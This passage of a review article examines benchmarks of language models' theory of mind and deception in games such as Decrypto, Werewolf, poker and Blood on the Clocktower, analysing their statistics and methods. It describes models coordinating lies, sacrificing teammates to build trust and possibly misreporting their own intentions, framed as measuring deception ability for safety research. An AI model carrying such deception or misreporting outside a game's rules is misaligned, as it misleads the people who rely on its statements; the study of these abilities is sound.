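The strong score requires more than an understanding of false beliefs. The three prompts were independent, so a model answering B could not see its answer to A and had to reconstruct it, whereas a child in the Smarties task can remember saying "Smarties". If a model has a 55% chance of choosing the same word again for each keyword, it will match all four only 9% of the time (0.55⁴ ≈ 0.09). In prompt C, a second interceptor could reasonably predict different words from the first, but the strong score counts this as a failure.

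The 2026 conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* compares the models' failures with those of children under five. Young children typically make the mistake of claiming they expected pencils all along. The equivalent mistake in Decrypto would be to repeat the real keywords. The weak version tests for this, and most models passed it.

### What Eve will guess

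The second experiment tests perspective taking, the ability to predict what someone else would conclude from only the information they have. It is modeled on Jean Piaget's three-mountain task, in which a child says what a scene looks like from another person's position. Right after Alice gives her hints, the researchers ask her to think step by step and predict Eve's guess.

On the first turn of one example, the keywords are hill, library, material and marriage, and the code is 1-4-3. Eve has seen no earlier hints, so whatever the hints are, she has one chance in 24 of guessing the code. Llama 3.1 70B correctly concluded that her guess would probably be random. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had hinted "slope", "ceremony" and "fabric", began by listing what Eve knows, starting with the four keywords, which are hidden from her. Both Claude and o1 predicted that Eve would guess 1-4-3.

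GPT-4o and the three reasoning models predicted on nearly every turn that Eve would intercept, but she did so on about 52% of turns. They attributed their own private knowledge to her. Reminding them in the prompt that the interceptor "does *NOT* know the secret keywords" did not fix this. In a published example, o1 repeated the reminder in its reasoning, then supposed that Eve would think of hill, marriage and material anyway and somehow give them the right numbers.

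Lupu and colleagues call this a double failure, because a player who expects Eve to guess the code should have chosen different hints. In the speaker model, if Eve knew the keywords, she would understand each hint as well as the literal listener does. With equal weights, Alice would then do best to maximize p × (1 − p), where Bob and Eve each have chance p of getting the code. The best value is p = 0.5, so she should give hints that even Bob would misread half the time. The language models instead gave hints so clear that other language models almost always understood them. They apparently took little account of Eve when choosing hints, and treated her as if she were Bob when the researchers asked about her.

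Success on false-belief stories may not carry over to this task. The mechanism that Sahin and colleagues found in two open models detects when a belief or photograph no longer matches the world. Eve never saw the keywords, so her beliefs about them are not out of date. The researchers tested only stories with one change and two possible answers, and suggest using interactive games such as Decrypto to test whether the mechanism matters outside such stories.

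### Did newer reasoning models do worse?

The paper's most striking claim is that reasoning models did significantly worse than older models at these psychological tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, repeats this claim as if it applied to Decrypto in general. That is wrong, because in the game itself Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best Bob among the models and DeepSeek-R1 was the best Eve.

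Even the narrower claim rests mostly on one model. Only two models in the experiments had no reasoning training, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. GPT-4o came out slightly before Llama 3.1, yet it also predicted an interception nearly every time. The results therefore show a difference between Llama and all the other models, rather than between older and newer models. All the strong scores were close to the minimum, and Llama's lead on the weak scores was small.

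The two measures of perspective taking conflict. Llama was the only model that did not constantly expect an interception, but it was also the least accurate at predicting Eve's actual guess. Accuracy is a poor measure here because it rewards models for always expecting an interception. A model that always predicts the correct code will be right whenever Eve intercepts, about 52% of the time, without considering her point of view. A model that realizes Eve is guessing blindly has to name one of many wrong codes and will usually miss. However, a model that answered at random would also predict few interceptions, so Llama's overall scores can't show how often it understood the situation, though its explanation on the first turn shows that it did at least once.

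Lupu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the failures come from training on problems with checkable answers, which rewards a model for always giving a definite answer. A direct test would compare the same model with and without reasoning, and would let Alice answer "Eve can only guess". *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) offers some evidence from other theory-of-mind tasks that the amount of reasoning matters. Limiting how long reasoning models thought improved their scores, but so did having non-reasoning models think step by step.

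### Newer models in other word games

The Decrypto scores above come from models released by February 2025. Newer models have played related games, though few of these include an eavesdropper. In Codenames, one player sees which words on a shared board belong to the team and gives a partner a one-word clue with a number. Opponents hear the clue too, but the main difficulty is avoiding words that the partner might pick by mistake. In one game from *MINDGAMES* (2026), an arena where models play against each other, the clue was "metal 3". The partner found "brass" and "plant", then failed to give a valid answer and lost the rest of the turn. A team can therefore do poorly after a good clue for reasons unrelated to theory of mind.

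In Taboo, a player describes a word without using it or certain related words. *Don't Say It!* (2026) compares descriptions by people and models on ten cards, with a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, as the guesser. Given ten guesses, Gemma found 30% of the words from human descriptions, 30% from those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25% from those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the test used so few cards and such a weak guesser, the results show little about which descriptions were better.

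*SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) comes closest to Decrypto. A model sees up to 12 words from one category, one of which is secret, and writes a message of at most five words. An ally who knows the secret must pick out the message from among five decoys, while an outsider tries to identify the secret. If the secret is "hat", a good message is "rabbit", because the ally can connect it to a magician's hat but the outsider can't easily guess "hat" from it.

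The researchers rescale both results so that random guessing counts as 0 and certainty in the right answer as 1, then multiply the ally's result by one minus the outsider's. If the ally picks the right message out of six with probability 0.9, the rescaled result is (0.9 − 1/6) / (5/6) = 0.88. If the outsider gives the secret word, one of 12, a probability of 0.4, the leak is (0.4 − 1/12) / (11/12) ≈ 0.345. The score is then 0.88 × 0.655, or about 0.58. Three open language models played both the ally and the outsider, and the table gives average scores as percentages.

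| Message written by | Ally | Leak to outsider | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.3 | 33.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 92.2 | 59.2 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 98.5 | 75.4 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 88.4 | 69.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 63.5 | 49.9 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 15.3 | 11.9 | 9.5 |
| A synonym for the category | 31.5 | 7.6 | 28.4 |

Most models were again too clear. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored lower than a program that only names the category in other words. Gemini's messages were barely more useful to the ally than a random word, which scored 7.9, so its result may reflect a technical problem.

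But the instructions explain part of the leak. Avsian and Heck told the models that the message "should strongly hint at the secret word" and should help distinguish it from the others, but they asked people for a word that would show knowledge of the secret without revealing it too directly. When each model wrote a first message and then a second one based on it, Gemma's leak fell from 59.2 to 26.4 and its score rose to 40.8. GPT-5.4 still scored only 22.6 with the same procedure, so the wording of the instructions may not be the only cause of its low score.

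The human score is also too high for a fair comparison. Three people wrote a message for each of 117 secrets, and the researchers kept only the highest-scoring of the three, while each model had one attempt at each of 1,394 secrets.

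## Lying and catching liars: Werewolf

In Werewolf, also called Mafia, the opponents pose as teammates, join the discussion and vote, whereas the eavesdropper in Decrypto hears every hint but can't join in. Unlike Taylor and Bergen's games, Werewolf requires some players to deceive.

A common version for language models has eight players: two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary villagers. The wolves know each other, and everyone else knows only their own role. Each night the wolves choose a victim, the Doctor chooses someone to protect, and the Seer learns one player's role. In the morning everyone hears who died, and the players debate and vote someone out. The villagers win if they remove both wolves, and the wolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players.

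### A day of accusations

Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes six-player games between 2025 models, in which the wolves had to outnumber the other players to win. On the second day of one game, four players were left. Grok 4 played the two wolves, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b played the Seer and a villager.

The Seer announced her role and correctly accused one of the wolves. He replied that he was the real Seer and had discovered that she was a wolf. The other wolf said he believed this claim and called for a vote against her. The villager voted with them, and the wolves won.

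The villager could have seen through the bluff. If the accused player had been telling the truth, the two wolves would have been his accuser and his supporter. The supporter would then have been trying to vote out his own partner, even though the wolves needed only one wrong vote by the village to win.

In another game, Kimi-K2, playing a wolf, lost track of who knew what and then, within a few lines, told a well-planned lie. Foaster's version adds a Witch, who can save the wolves' victim once and poison a player once. After a night with no deaths, Kimi-K2 wondered aloud why the wolves had picked a particular quiet player. That player pointed out that only the wolves and the Witch could know whom the wolves had attacked. Kimi-K2 then claimed to be the Witch, reasoning privately that the real Witch might stay silent to avoid exposing herself. The claim stalled the discussion, though the Witch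 later poisoned Kimi-K2.

### What a win rate mixes

A win rate does not measure these skills separately. The Seer in the first game knew for certain that one player was a wolf, but lost because she could not persuade one villager. Wolves can also win without lying well if the villagers accuse one another.

Luck matters a great deal too. Suppose the eight-player game has no Seer or Doctor, and the village draws lots each day to decide who leaves. The first night leaves two wolves and five villagers. The villagers' chance of winning, worked out from the end of the game backwards, is:

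| Players left at the start of the day | Villagers' chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 wolf, 2 villagers | 1/3 |
| 1 wolf, 4 villagers | 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15 |
| 2 wolves, 3 villagers | 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15 |
| 2 wolves, 5 villagers | 2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 = 8/35 |

The last figure is about 23%, so wolves who never spoke would win 77% of the time. According to *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026), an analysis of the television version, *The Traitors*, a majority with no information can do no better than vote at random. But if each person picks a name at random, the traitors can coordinate their votes without anyone noticing. To prevent this, the paper proposes that everyone vote for the person on their left. Each player then receives one vote, and anyone who breaks the pattern stands out.

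Foaster calculates separate Elo ratings for a model's games as a wolf and as a villager. This separates deceiving from resisting deception, but a wolf's rating still depends on a mix of its lying, its persuasion and the mistakes of the villagers it played against.

### Scoring each statement

Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, try to measure lying and detection directly. After every public statement in an eight-player game, the speaker privately reports whether it was deceptive and, if so, which of four labels fits:

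- omission: leaving out relevant information
- distortion: exaggerating, minimizing or reframing something true
- misdirection: drawing attention away from relevant facts
- fabrication: inventing something false

The other players judge the same statement and rate their suspicion from 0 to 1. Each listener's running score is 0.7 times the newest rating plus 0.3 times the earlier score. If a listener's score was 0.3 and they rate a new statement 0.9, the score rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72.

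Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 games but don't name the models they used. The wolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. The villagers won less often than they would have by drawing lots, even though they had a Seer and a Doctor. One possible reason is that a vote without a majority removed nobody, which gave the wolves another night.

The published rates of lying contradict one another. The abstract reports 7,320 statements, with wolves deceiving in 31% of their turns. The table of results by role has only 324 statements, and wolves labeled 76% of theirs deceptive:

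| Role | Statements | Speaker called it deceptive | Listeners who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 71% | 50% |
| Werewolf | 74 | 76% | 60% |
| Seer | 61 | 74% | 62% |
| Doctor | 39 | 69% | 61% |

The paper also reports an average of 32.4 statements per game, which would give 324 statements in ten games and 3,240 in 100. Neither the 31% nor the 76% is a reliable measure of how often the wolves lied.

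The detection scores have similar problems. Agarwal and colleagues report that 72% of accusations were correct, that listeners caught 48% of deceptive statements, and that 52% of all judgments were right. Their own counts give 77%, 57% and 57%, respectively. Even these higher figures are poor, because speakers had labeled 72% of the judged statements deceptive, so a listener who called every statement a lie would have been right 72% of the time.

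Listeners called 58% of omissions deceptive but only 40% of fabrications, though the second figure is uncertain because there were only 28 fabrications. The paper's text states the opposite, that listeners miss omissions and catch fabrications. Listeners also distrusted 51% of the statements that speakers had labeled honest.

The labels are a more basic weakness. Ordinary villagers have little reason to lie and were instructed to be open, yet they called 71% of their own statements deceptive. They probably applied the label to any cautious or incomplete remark, because "omission" can describe almost any sentence in a game where nearly everyone holds something back.

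Asking the speaker can be useful because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes and intends. Agarwal and colleagues also collect the speaker's reasons, which can help distinguish a lie from a mistake. But a model may misreport its intentions, and they acknowledge that asking about them may change how it plays. The game program tracks every role and night action, so it could check a claim such as "I am the Seer" without asking anyone. This would reliably label many fabrications, but not omissions or misdirection.

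Agarwal and colleagues suspect that models' ability to deceive improves faster than their ability to detect deception, but their experiment can't test this because it doesn't compare models. *Carrot-Parsnip* offers some evidence that the two abilities don't always go together. In this much simpler game, players talk for three rounds and then vote on who is the hidden "Parsnip". Models that were much better at finding the Parsnip were not necessarily better at playing it.

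### Human and model games before the same detector

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compare models with people by giving another model transcripts of games played by both. Ten copies of GPT-4o (2024) played each of 35 games, with two mafia members and no special roles. Each copy repeatedly decided whether to send a message or wait, as people do in a group chat, instead of taking turns. The human transcripts came from 28 games among paid online workers.

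GPT-4 Turbo (2023) read each transcript with the players' roles removed and named two suspects. It repeated this for each day of a game, reading up to the end of that day, so most games count several times in the averages. The table shows how often it named at least one mafia member. The last column shows the chance of doing so by guessing in a ten-player game, excluding players the mafia had killed at night, who are obviously innocent.

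| Transcript up to | Model games (%) | Human games (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31 | 46 | 38 |
| Day 2 | 51 | 57 | 42 |
| Day 3 | 69 | 74 | 46 |
| Day 4 | 78 | 63 | 52 |
| Average | 52.3 | 58.6 | |

The detector named both mafia members in 8.1% of its readings of model games and 12.6% of its readings of human games. Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than people.

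The difference is too small to support this. The averages come from 111 readings of model games and 87 of human games. Even if those readings were independent, chance could produce a gap of about 14 percentage points in either direction. The observed gap in finding at least one mafia member is 6 points. The order also reverses on day 4, although only nine model games and eight human games lasted that long.

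The transcripts also differed greatly in length, averaging about 30,000 words for a model game and about 430 for a human game. Kao and colleagues argue that length did not confuse the detector, because its accuracy rose as it read more days. But each new day also adds votes and another obviously innocent victim, which would help even a detector that could not follow the conversation.

No person tried to catch the models in this experiment, so its results are weak evidence of how well they deceive people. GPT-4o deceived other copies of GPT-4o, and the detector was another OpenAI model. The mafia may blend in simply because all ten players are copies of one model and talk at length in the same style. Among people, that style might give a model away. A direct test would have people play with models in both roles and record whom they suspect and why.

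### Copying skilled players

In *Beyond Survival*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) score a model's choices rather than whether it survives or wins, because a player with strong teammates can win despite bad decisions. They collected more than 80 games from *Panda Kill*, a television program on which people play Werewolf, and marked the decisive moments of the winning side's most valuable player.

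At each moment, a model receives the information that was public at the time and chooses one of nine options. The correct option describes what the human player did. The questions cover identifying roles, choosing a strategy, handling deception, persuading others and weighing alternatives.

One question comes from a variant in which a wolf can end the day at once by revealing himself. Player 7, a wolf posing as a villager with a protective power, argues that if his side were wolves they would already have won. He then dares the wolves to reveal themselves and kill player 11. The villagers take this as a sarcastic defense, but the correct answer is that he is secretly telling a partner to end the day and pointing out the players to kill. As with a hint in Decrypto, he has to get a message to his partners without the other listeners noticing it.

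Song and colleagues tested 15 models. Guessing would score 11%.

| Model (2025) | Nine-option questions | Same vote as the human player | Identifying opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0 | 73.3 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.4 | 64.2 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5 | 60.3 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.2 | 78.2 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.8 | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.7 | 36.4 | 49.6 |

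The models were usually best at choosing persuasive statements and weaker at handling deception and weighing alternatives. GPT-5, for example, scored 79.5% on persuasion but about 52% on each of the other two.

Gemini 2.5 Pro led by more than 10 points on the nine-option questions, but this result should be treated with caution because Song and colleagues used the same model to write the questions and the wrong options. It did not lead on the two tasks whose answers come directly from the game records. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp matched more of the human votes, and four models were better at identifying opponents.

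Treating one expert's move as the only right answer is also a problem, because another move might have worked as well, and the expert may have won in spite of this one. Vote matching at least allows for bluffing, since a model playing a wolf gets credit for voting against an innocent player if the human wolf did the same. But no part of the test requires a model to invent a lie, tell it to suspicious players and defend it afterwards.

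The researchers also tested the models with neutral summaries in place of the players' speeches. Scores on voting and identifying opponents rose by about 7% relative to earlier scores for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), and by less for most of the other models. This suggests that some models make some of their mistakes because a speaker persuades them to make a bad choice.

### Game Arena

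Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, run Game Arena, a public platform where models play each other. It began with chess in 2025 and added Werewolf and poker in February 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, presents Werewolf partly as a safe setting for safety research, since it tests a model's ability to deceive and to detect manipulation.

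*Game Arena*, a September 2026 report by the system's developers (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues), covers 31,472 eight-player Werewolf games among leading models of early 2026. Before each action, a model receives the events it is allowed to know about and writes private reasoning. Its instructions are to put its team's victory ahead of its own survival.

Raw win rates would be misleading because the two sides don't have equal chances of winning. Suppose wolves win 70% of games and two models are equally skilled. If one is a wolf in 60 games out of 100 and the other in 40, the first should win 54 games and the second 46. Over thousands of games, the difference in how often each model is a wolf mostly evens out, but a single win rate still wouldn't show that a model lies well and detects lies badly.

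Game Arena therefore estimates how much a model adds to its team's results in each role and combines the estimates into one rating, where zero means breaking even. The method comes from *Reevaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which examines whether rising Elo scores reflect real progress across different skills. The method rates models against an equilibrium, a mix of players that no side would gain by switching away from.

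Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf ranking and contributed positively both as wolves and in the village roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning lowered their teams' results when they played the Seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest they had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion. GPT-5 mini had a strongly negative effect in every role. Google makes the Gemini models and helps run the platform, but the games have definite winners, so no judge could favor a model's style.

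### Poker: hidden cards without conversation

Poker also depends on private information and deception, but the players in Game Arena cannot talk. A player can bluff by betting heavily with weak cards, which misleads opponents but isn't a lie in the traditional sense because the player makes no statement.

The right amount of bluffing in poker can also be calculated. Suppose there are 10 chips in the pot and a player bets 10 more. The opponent must pay 10 for a chance to win 20. If a third of these bets are bluffs, calling wins 20 a third of the time and loses 10 otherwise, so it gains nothing on average. Even an opponent who knows how often the player bluffs can't exploit it. A wolf has no such formula, because the villagers' reaction depends on the story and on everything else the wolf has said.

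Each pair of models played 20,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em. To reduce the effect of luck, they played every series of 100 deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. They saw both players' cards after each hand, which helped them learn their opponent's habits within a series. The results are in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Hands it chose to bet on (%) | Folded to an opening raise (%) |
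|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 96 | 8 |
| o3 | +29.7 | 89 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 92 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 83 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 69 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 55 | 44 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 90 | 21 |

Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two best Werewolf players, lost money at poker. It folded often, which is expensive in a two-player game because each player must make a forced bet on every hand. But playing more hands is not enough to avoid heavy losses. GPT-5 mini lost more than the 75 big blinds per 100 hands that a player would lose by folding every hand.

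Models that are good at Werewolf are evidently not always good at poker. The absence of conversation in poker may explain this, but so may the different number of players, the need to calculate odds or the lack of alliances. In poker, models also had instructions to follow a mathematically optimal strategy and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits.

Newer models have since joined the platform. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranks 39 models across ten games as of November 2026. Its ratings use the Elo scale and give every game equal total weight. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356. With a 68-point lead over Fable, Carbon should score about 60% against it across the games.

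This ranking does not show which model is now best at hiding or detecting information. The poker results cover only 28 of the models and end on October 8, and a model's overall rating is a poor guide to how well it plays poker. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal overall ratings, but Sol won 118 of their 200 poker matches, while Opus did better at most board games. Werewolf is not among the ten games. However, *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes matches in which models of late 2026 played Blood on the Clocktower, a longer hidden-role game.

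## Team deception over a long game: Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower is a game like Werewolf, but players have to keep up their lies for longer and through more checks. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel built a benchmark around it, Clocktower Bench, and published the results on November 5, 2026. The results cover much newer models than most academic tests do.

The basic structure is the same as in Werewolf. Players vote each day on whom to execute, and one evil player, the Demon, secretly kills someone each night. The other evil players are minions. The good team wins if it executes the Demon before the Demon kills off the good players.

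### What the game adds to Werewolf

In most games of Werewolf, the majority of players are ordinary villagers with nothing to report. In Blood on the Clocktower, every player has a role with its own ability, as Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* explains. A lie therefore has to fit with what many different people have learned. These are some of the roles:

| Role | Team | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Good | Learns at the start that one of two players is a particular minion |
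| Undertaker | Good | Learns the role of a player the town has executed |
| Saint | Good | Loses the game for the good team if the town executes them |
| Baron | Evil | Before the game starts, gives two more good players roles that hinder their own team |
| Scarlet Woman | Evil | Becomes the Demon if the Demon dies |
| Poisoner | Evil | Secretly makes another player's ability fail |

Honest players can report false information because they can be drunk or poisoned without knowing it, according to *GOTW Blood On the Clocktower* (2026), a post on a university's tabletop games site. An Investigator and an Undertaker who contradict each other may both be telling the truth as they know it, whereas if two Werewolf players both claim to be the Seer, at least one is lying. Contradictions, the main clue that models used to spot white lies in TactfulToM, are therefore a much less reliable sign of lying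 in Blood on the Clocktower.

Dead players can still talk and still have a vote, according to Draughts London's rules guide, *Blood on the Clocktower*. The Demon can kill a player to stop them from learning anything new, but the dead player can still tell the town what they already know.

Players can also talk in private. Evil players use these conversations to agree on a story, and good players use them to share information with people they trust. The good team has to pool its facts, as in HiddenBench, but some of the players it shares them with are evil.

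### An accusation that was true

In the first game Patel describes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) played the evil team and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) played the good team. The Demon, Harper, claimed to be the Investigator. Another evil player, Alex, was the Baron, whose ability had already taken effect before the game began. In a private message, Alex suggested that Harper accuse him: "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper."

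Harper did so, and the town executed Alex. The real Undertaker, a good player, then learned Alex's role and told everyone that Harper's information had been right. Harper became the most trusted player at the table, kept killing good players at night, and won.

Harper's accusation was true, and he lied only about how he knew. The most convincing support for the lie came from an honest opponent, who reported a real result. Alex had predicted this before knowing whether the game had an Undertaker, by working out what an Undertaker would learn and how the rest of the town would interpret it. In the Werewolf game between Grok 4 and gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, the second wolf only had to back up his partner's claim for one vote.

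The town's mistake was to treat a correct accusation as proof of honesty. An evil player knows who the minions are and can accuse one correctly at any time. What the Undertaker's report proves therefore depends on how willing an evil team is to sacrifice a member. Suppose the town initially thinks there is a 30% chance that Harper is evil. Suppose also that a real Investigator, who has to choose between two players, accuses the right one 60% of the time, and that an evil player posing as the Investigator accuses a teammate with probability s. After the Undertaker confirms the accusation, Bayes' rule gives

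P(Harper is evil) = 0.3 × s / (0.3 × s + 0.7 × 0.6)

| Chance that a false Investigator accuses a teammate (s) | Chance that Harper is evil |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 90% | 39% |

If evil teams almost never sacrifice anyone, the town is right to trust Harper. If they do it 60% of the time, the confirmation is no evidence either way, and above that rate it should make the town more suspicious of Harper. The percentages are invented, but the good team needed some estimate of this rate, s, and to make one they had to consider what the evil team expected the town to believe.

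### A trap for the next day

In another game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). One of the good players was the Saint. When four players were ready to execute him on day 3, he warned them that executing him would end the game at once if he was telling the truth.

Later, with the Saint's encouragement, the town turned on Jules, who was the Demon. One of the minions could take over as the Demon if Jules died, and she noted in her private reasoning that the town would have no way to know this had happened. She joined the calls to execute Jules and proposed that, if the game continued after his death, the town should execute the Saint the next day.

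This sounded reasonable because the Demon's death normally ends the game. If the game went on, Jules would seem to have been innocent, and the Saint, who had pushed for his execution, would look like an evil player falsely claiming a convenient role. The Saint was sure that Jules was the Demon, so he called it a "fair deal". In his last words, Jules supported the plan by telling the town to remember the next morning that the Saint was the one who had lied.

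Voting against the real Demon would make the minion look like a loyal member of the town just as she became the new Demon. If the town then kept its promise and executed the Saint, the evil team would win immediately.

The condition depended on a bad inference, which the Saint could have caught before agreeing. Under the standard rules, players know which roles might be in the game, so they know that a minion may be able to replace a dead Demon. Suppose the town is 80% sure that Jules is the Demon and thinks there is a 40% chance that a minion can replace him. The game then continues after his death in 32% of cases because the Demon has a successor (0.8 × 0.4), and in 20% because Jules was innocent. If it does continue, the chance that Jules was the Demon is 0.32 / 0.52, or about 62%. The town should be less certain than before that he was the Demon, but it has no good reason to execute the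 Saint.

Patel regards such secret joint schemes, with bluffs improvised as new information comes in, as a sign of how capable the models have become, but he also says the games show the limits of their long-term strategy and reasoning. Both good teams failed to think far enough ahead or deeply enough about their opponents' plans. The Saint's team considered what would happen if it was right about Jules but didn't consider other explanations for the game continuing.

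### How large a lead of 430 points is

Patel's ratings come from 386 games. In each, copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. He spent about $20,000 building the software and running the models, or roughly $52 per game. At that rate, matching the number of games in Game Arena's Werewolf report would cost about $1.6 million.

GPT-6 Astra came first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Opus 4.6. Under the Elo formula, Astra should win about 92% of its games against Opus 4.6, as Patel says (1 / (1 + 10^(−430/400)) ≈ 0.92).

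*El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026) repeats these figures from Patel and adds that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, is 580 points behind Astra. By subtraction, GPT-5.4 is about 150 points behind Opus 4.6.

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Lead | Odds of winning | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 4.6 | 430 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | 150 | 2.4 to 1 | 70% |
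| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.4 | 580 | 28 to 1 | 97% |

When rating leads are added, the corresponding odds multiply, so odds of 12 and 2.4 combine to about 28. This lets a rating system predict the result between two models that have rarely or never met, but it assumes that skill is a single quantity. That may not hold in a game where each model has to lie on one side and detect lies on the other. A model that is excellent at lying but poor at detecting lies could do better against some opponents than its rating predicts, and worse against others.

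The 92% is therefore a prediction based on all the games, and may differ from the two models' actual record against each other. If ten models took part, there would be 45 pairs, averaging fewer than nine games each. A record of nine wins in ten games would be compatible with a true win rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. Results against shared opponents make the estimate more precise than head-to-head games alone would.

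The margins of error on Clocktower Radio, a separate benchmark that uses the same game, give an idea of the remaining uncertainty in Patel's ratings. On its leaderboard in May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was rated 1,747 ± 105 after 34 matches, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro was rated 1,743 ± 101 after 26. If Patel's ratings had margins of about 100 points and independent errors, Astra's lead over Opus 4.6 would be between about 290 and 570 points, and its predicted win rate between 84% and 96%. The improvement since February would still be large, but smaller differences between models near the top could easily be due to chance.

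### Better liars or better detectives?

Blanco reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are almost equally good as the evil team. OpenAI's advantage is on the good team, where its models are more skeptical of a single piece of evidence. Both games above fit this pattern: an Anthropic model was deceived each time, once by an OpenAI model and once by a newer Anthropic one. In the first game, the town trusted Harper after a single confirmation. But Patel chose these games because the deception was impressive, so they can't show how often each company's models fall for a lie.

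Astra's lead over Opus 4.6 is too large to come from only one side of the game. If Astra plays both sides equally often and wins 92% overall, it must win at least 84% of its games as the evil team, because even if it won every game as the good team, it would need 84% as the evil team to average 92%. The same minimum applies to its games as the good team.Lying very well could explain Astra's results as the evil team, but so could Opus 4.6 being easy to fool, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing how different evil teams do against the same good team.

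Clocktower Radio publishes separate win rates for each team. Kimi K2.6 won 76% of its games on the good team and 74% on the evil team, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88% and 58%. Their overall ratings are almost identical, but these results suggest that MiMo is better at deduction and worse at deception than Kimi. The evil-team rates probably represent 15 wins in 26 games for MiMo and 25 in 34 for Kimi, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

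A model that was reluctant to lie would lose more often on the evil team, however well it understood the game. Anthropic's ban on white lies does not cover bluffs in a game, and Opus 5.5 evidently had no trouble deceiving the Saint. The two companies' models also nearly tied on the evil side, so there is no sign that refusals held Anthropic's models back. But the results could also be this close if Anthropic's models were better at lying and sometimes refused to do it.

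### What else could affect the scores

Each team consists of copies of one model, so the ratings measure teamwork only in self-play. They do not show whether Astra could run Alex and Harper's scheme with another model or a person as its partner.

The arrangement may also give the good team a clue that human players don't have, because each team writes in the style of a different model. A model that recognizes its own style could find the Demon's team without examining anyone's story. Mixing models within each team, or having another model rewrite every message in a neutral style, would remove this clue.

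Errors in the software that runs the game can also distort results. Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* lists several that its developers corrected in April 2026. One occasionally ended a game wrongly because the program removed the poison from a Saint or a Mayor, both good roles, before checking whether anyone had won. Poison disables the Saint's ability, so executing a poisoned Saint should not lose the game. Another gave the Demon different feedback when a night attack was blocked, which could reveal that the victim had protection. A model that used this information would have looked better at deduction than it was.

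Luck in the set-up is another problem, since some combinations of roles favor one side. Clocktower Radio has each pair of models play every match twice, swapping teams for the second game, but until mid-April the two games could start differently. The developers then made the random choices identical so that both games start from the same position. They also gave the Drunk, a good player who believes they have another role, the same false role in both games.

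They also replaced Elo with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same formula for win probabilities but fits all the results at once. Ordinary Elo updates ratings after each game, so the order of the games affects the final ratings, which can matter when each model plays only a few dozen matches.

None of these tests shows directly how well a model would deceive people, because every listener was a language model. The highlights also don't show how often models attempt a sacrifice like Alex's, or how often a town sees through one. According to Blanco, the Clocktower Bench website has 538 games with the full reasoning of every player. Researchers could use those records to measure how often such plans succeed and check whether good players ever identify an opponent by writing style.

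## Whether belief-tracking scores predict play

Belief questions take much less compute than hundreds of games, so it would be useful if they predicted how well a model cooperates or deceives. SimpleToM found that models often correctly identify what a character knows but mispredict her next action, though both parts of the test are questions about a story. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) calls most such tests "spectatorial", because the model only answers questions about other people. A few studies have tested the same models both as spectators and as players.

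### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what another player will do) from functional theory of mind (choosing moves that suit that player). They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so perfect play earns 1 point per round and random play averages 0. The table shows how far each player fell short of perfect play, in points per round.

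| Player | Opponent's moves predicted (%) | Points lost in play | Points lost if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
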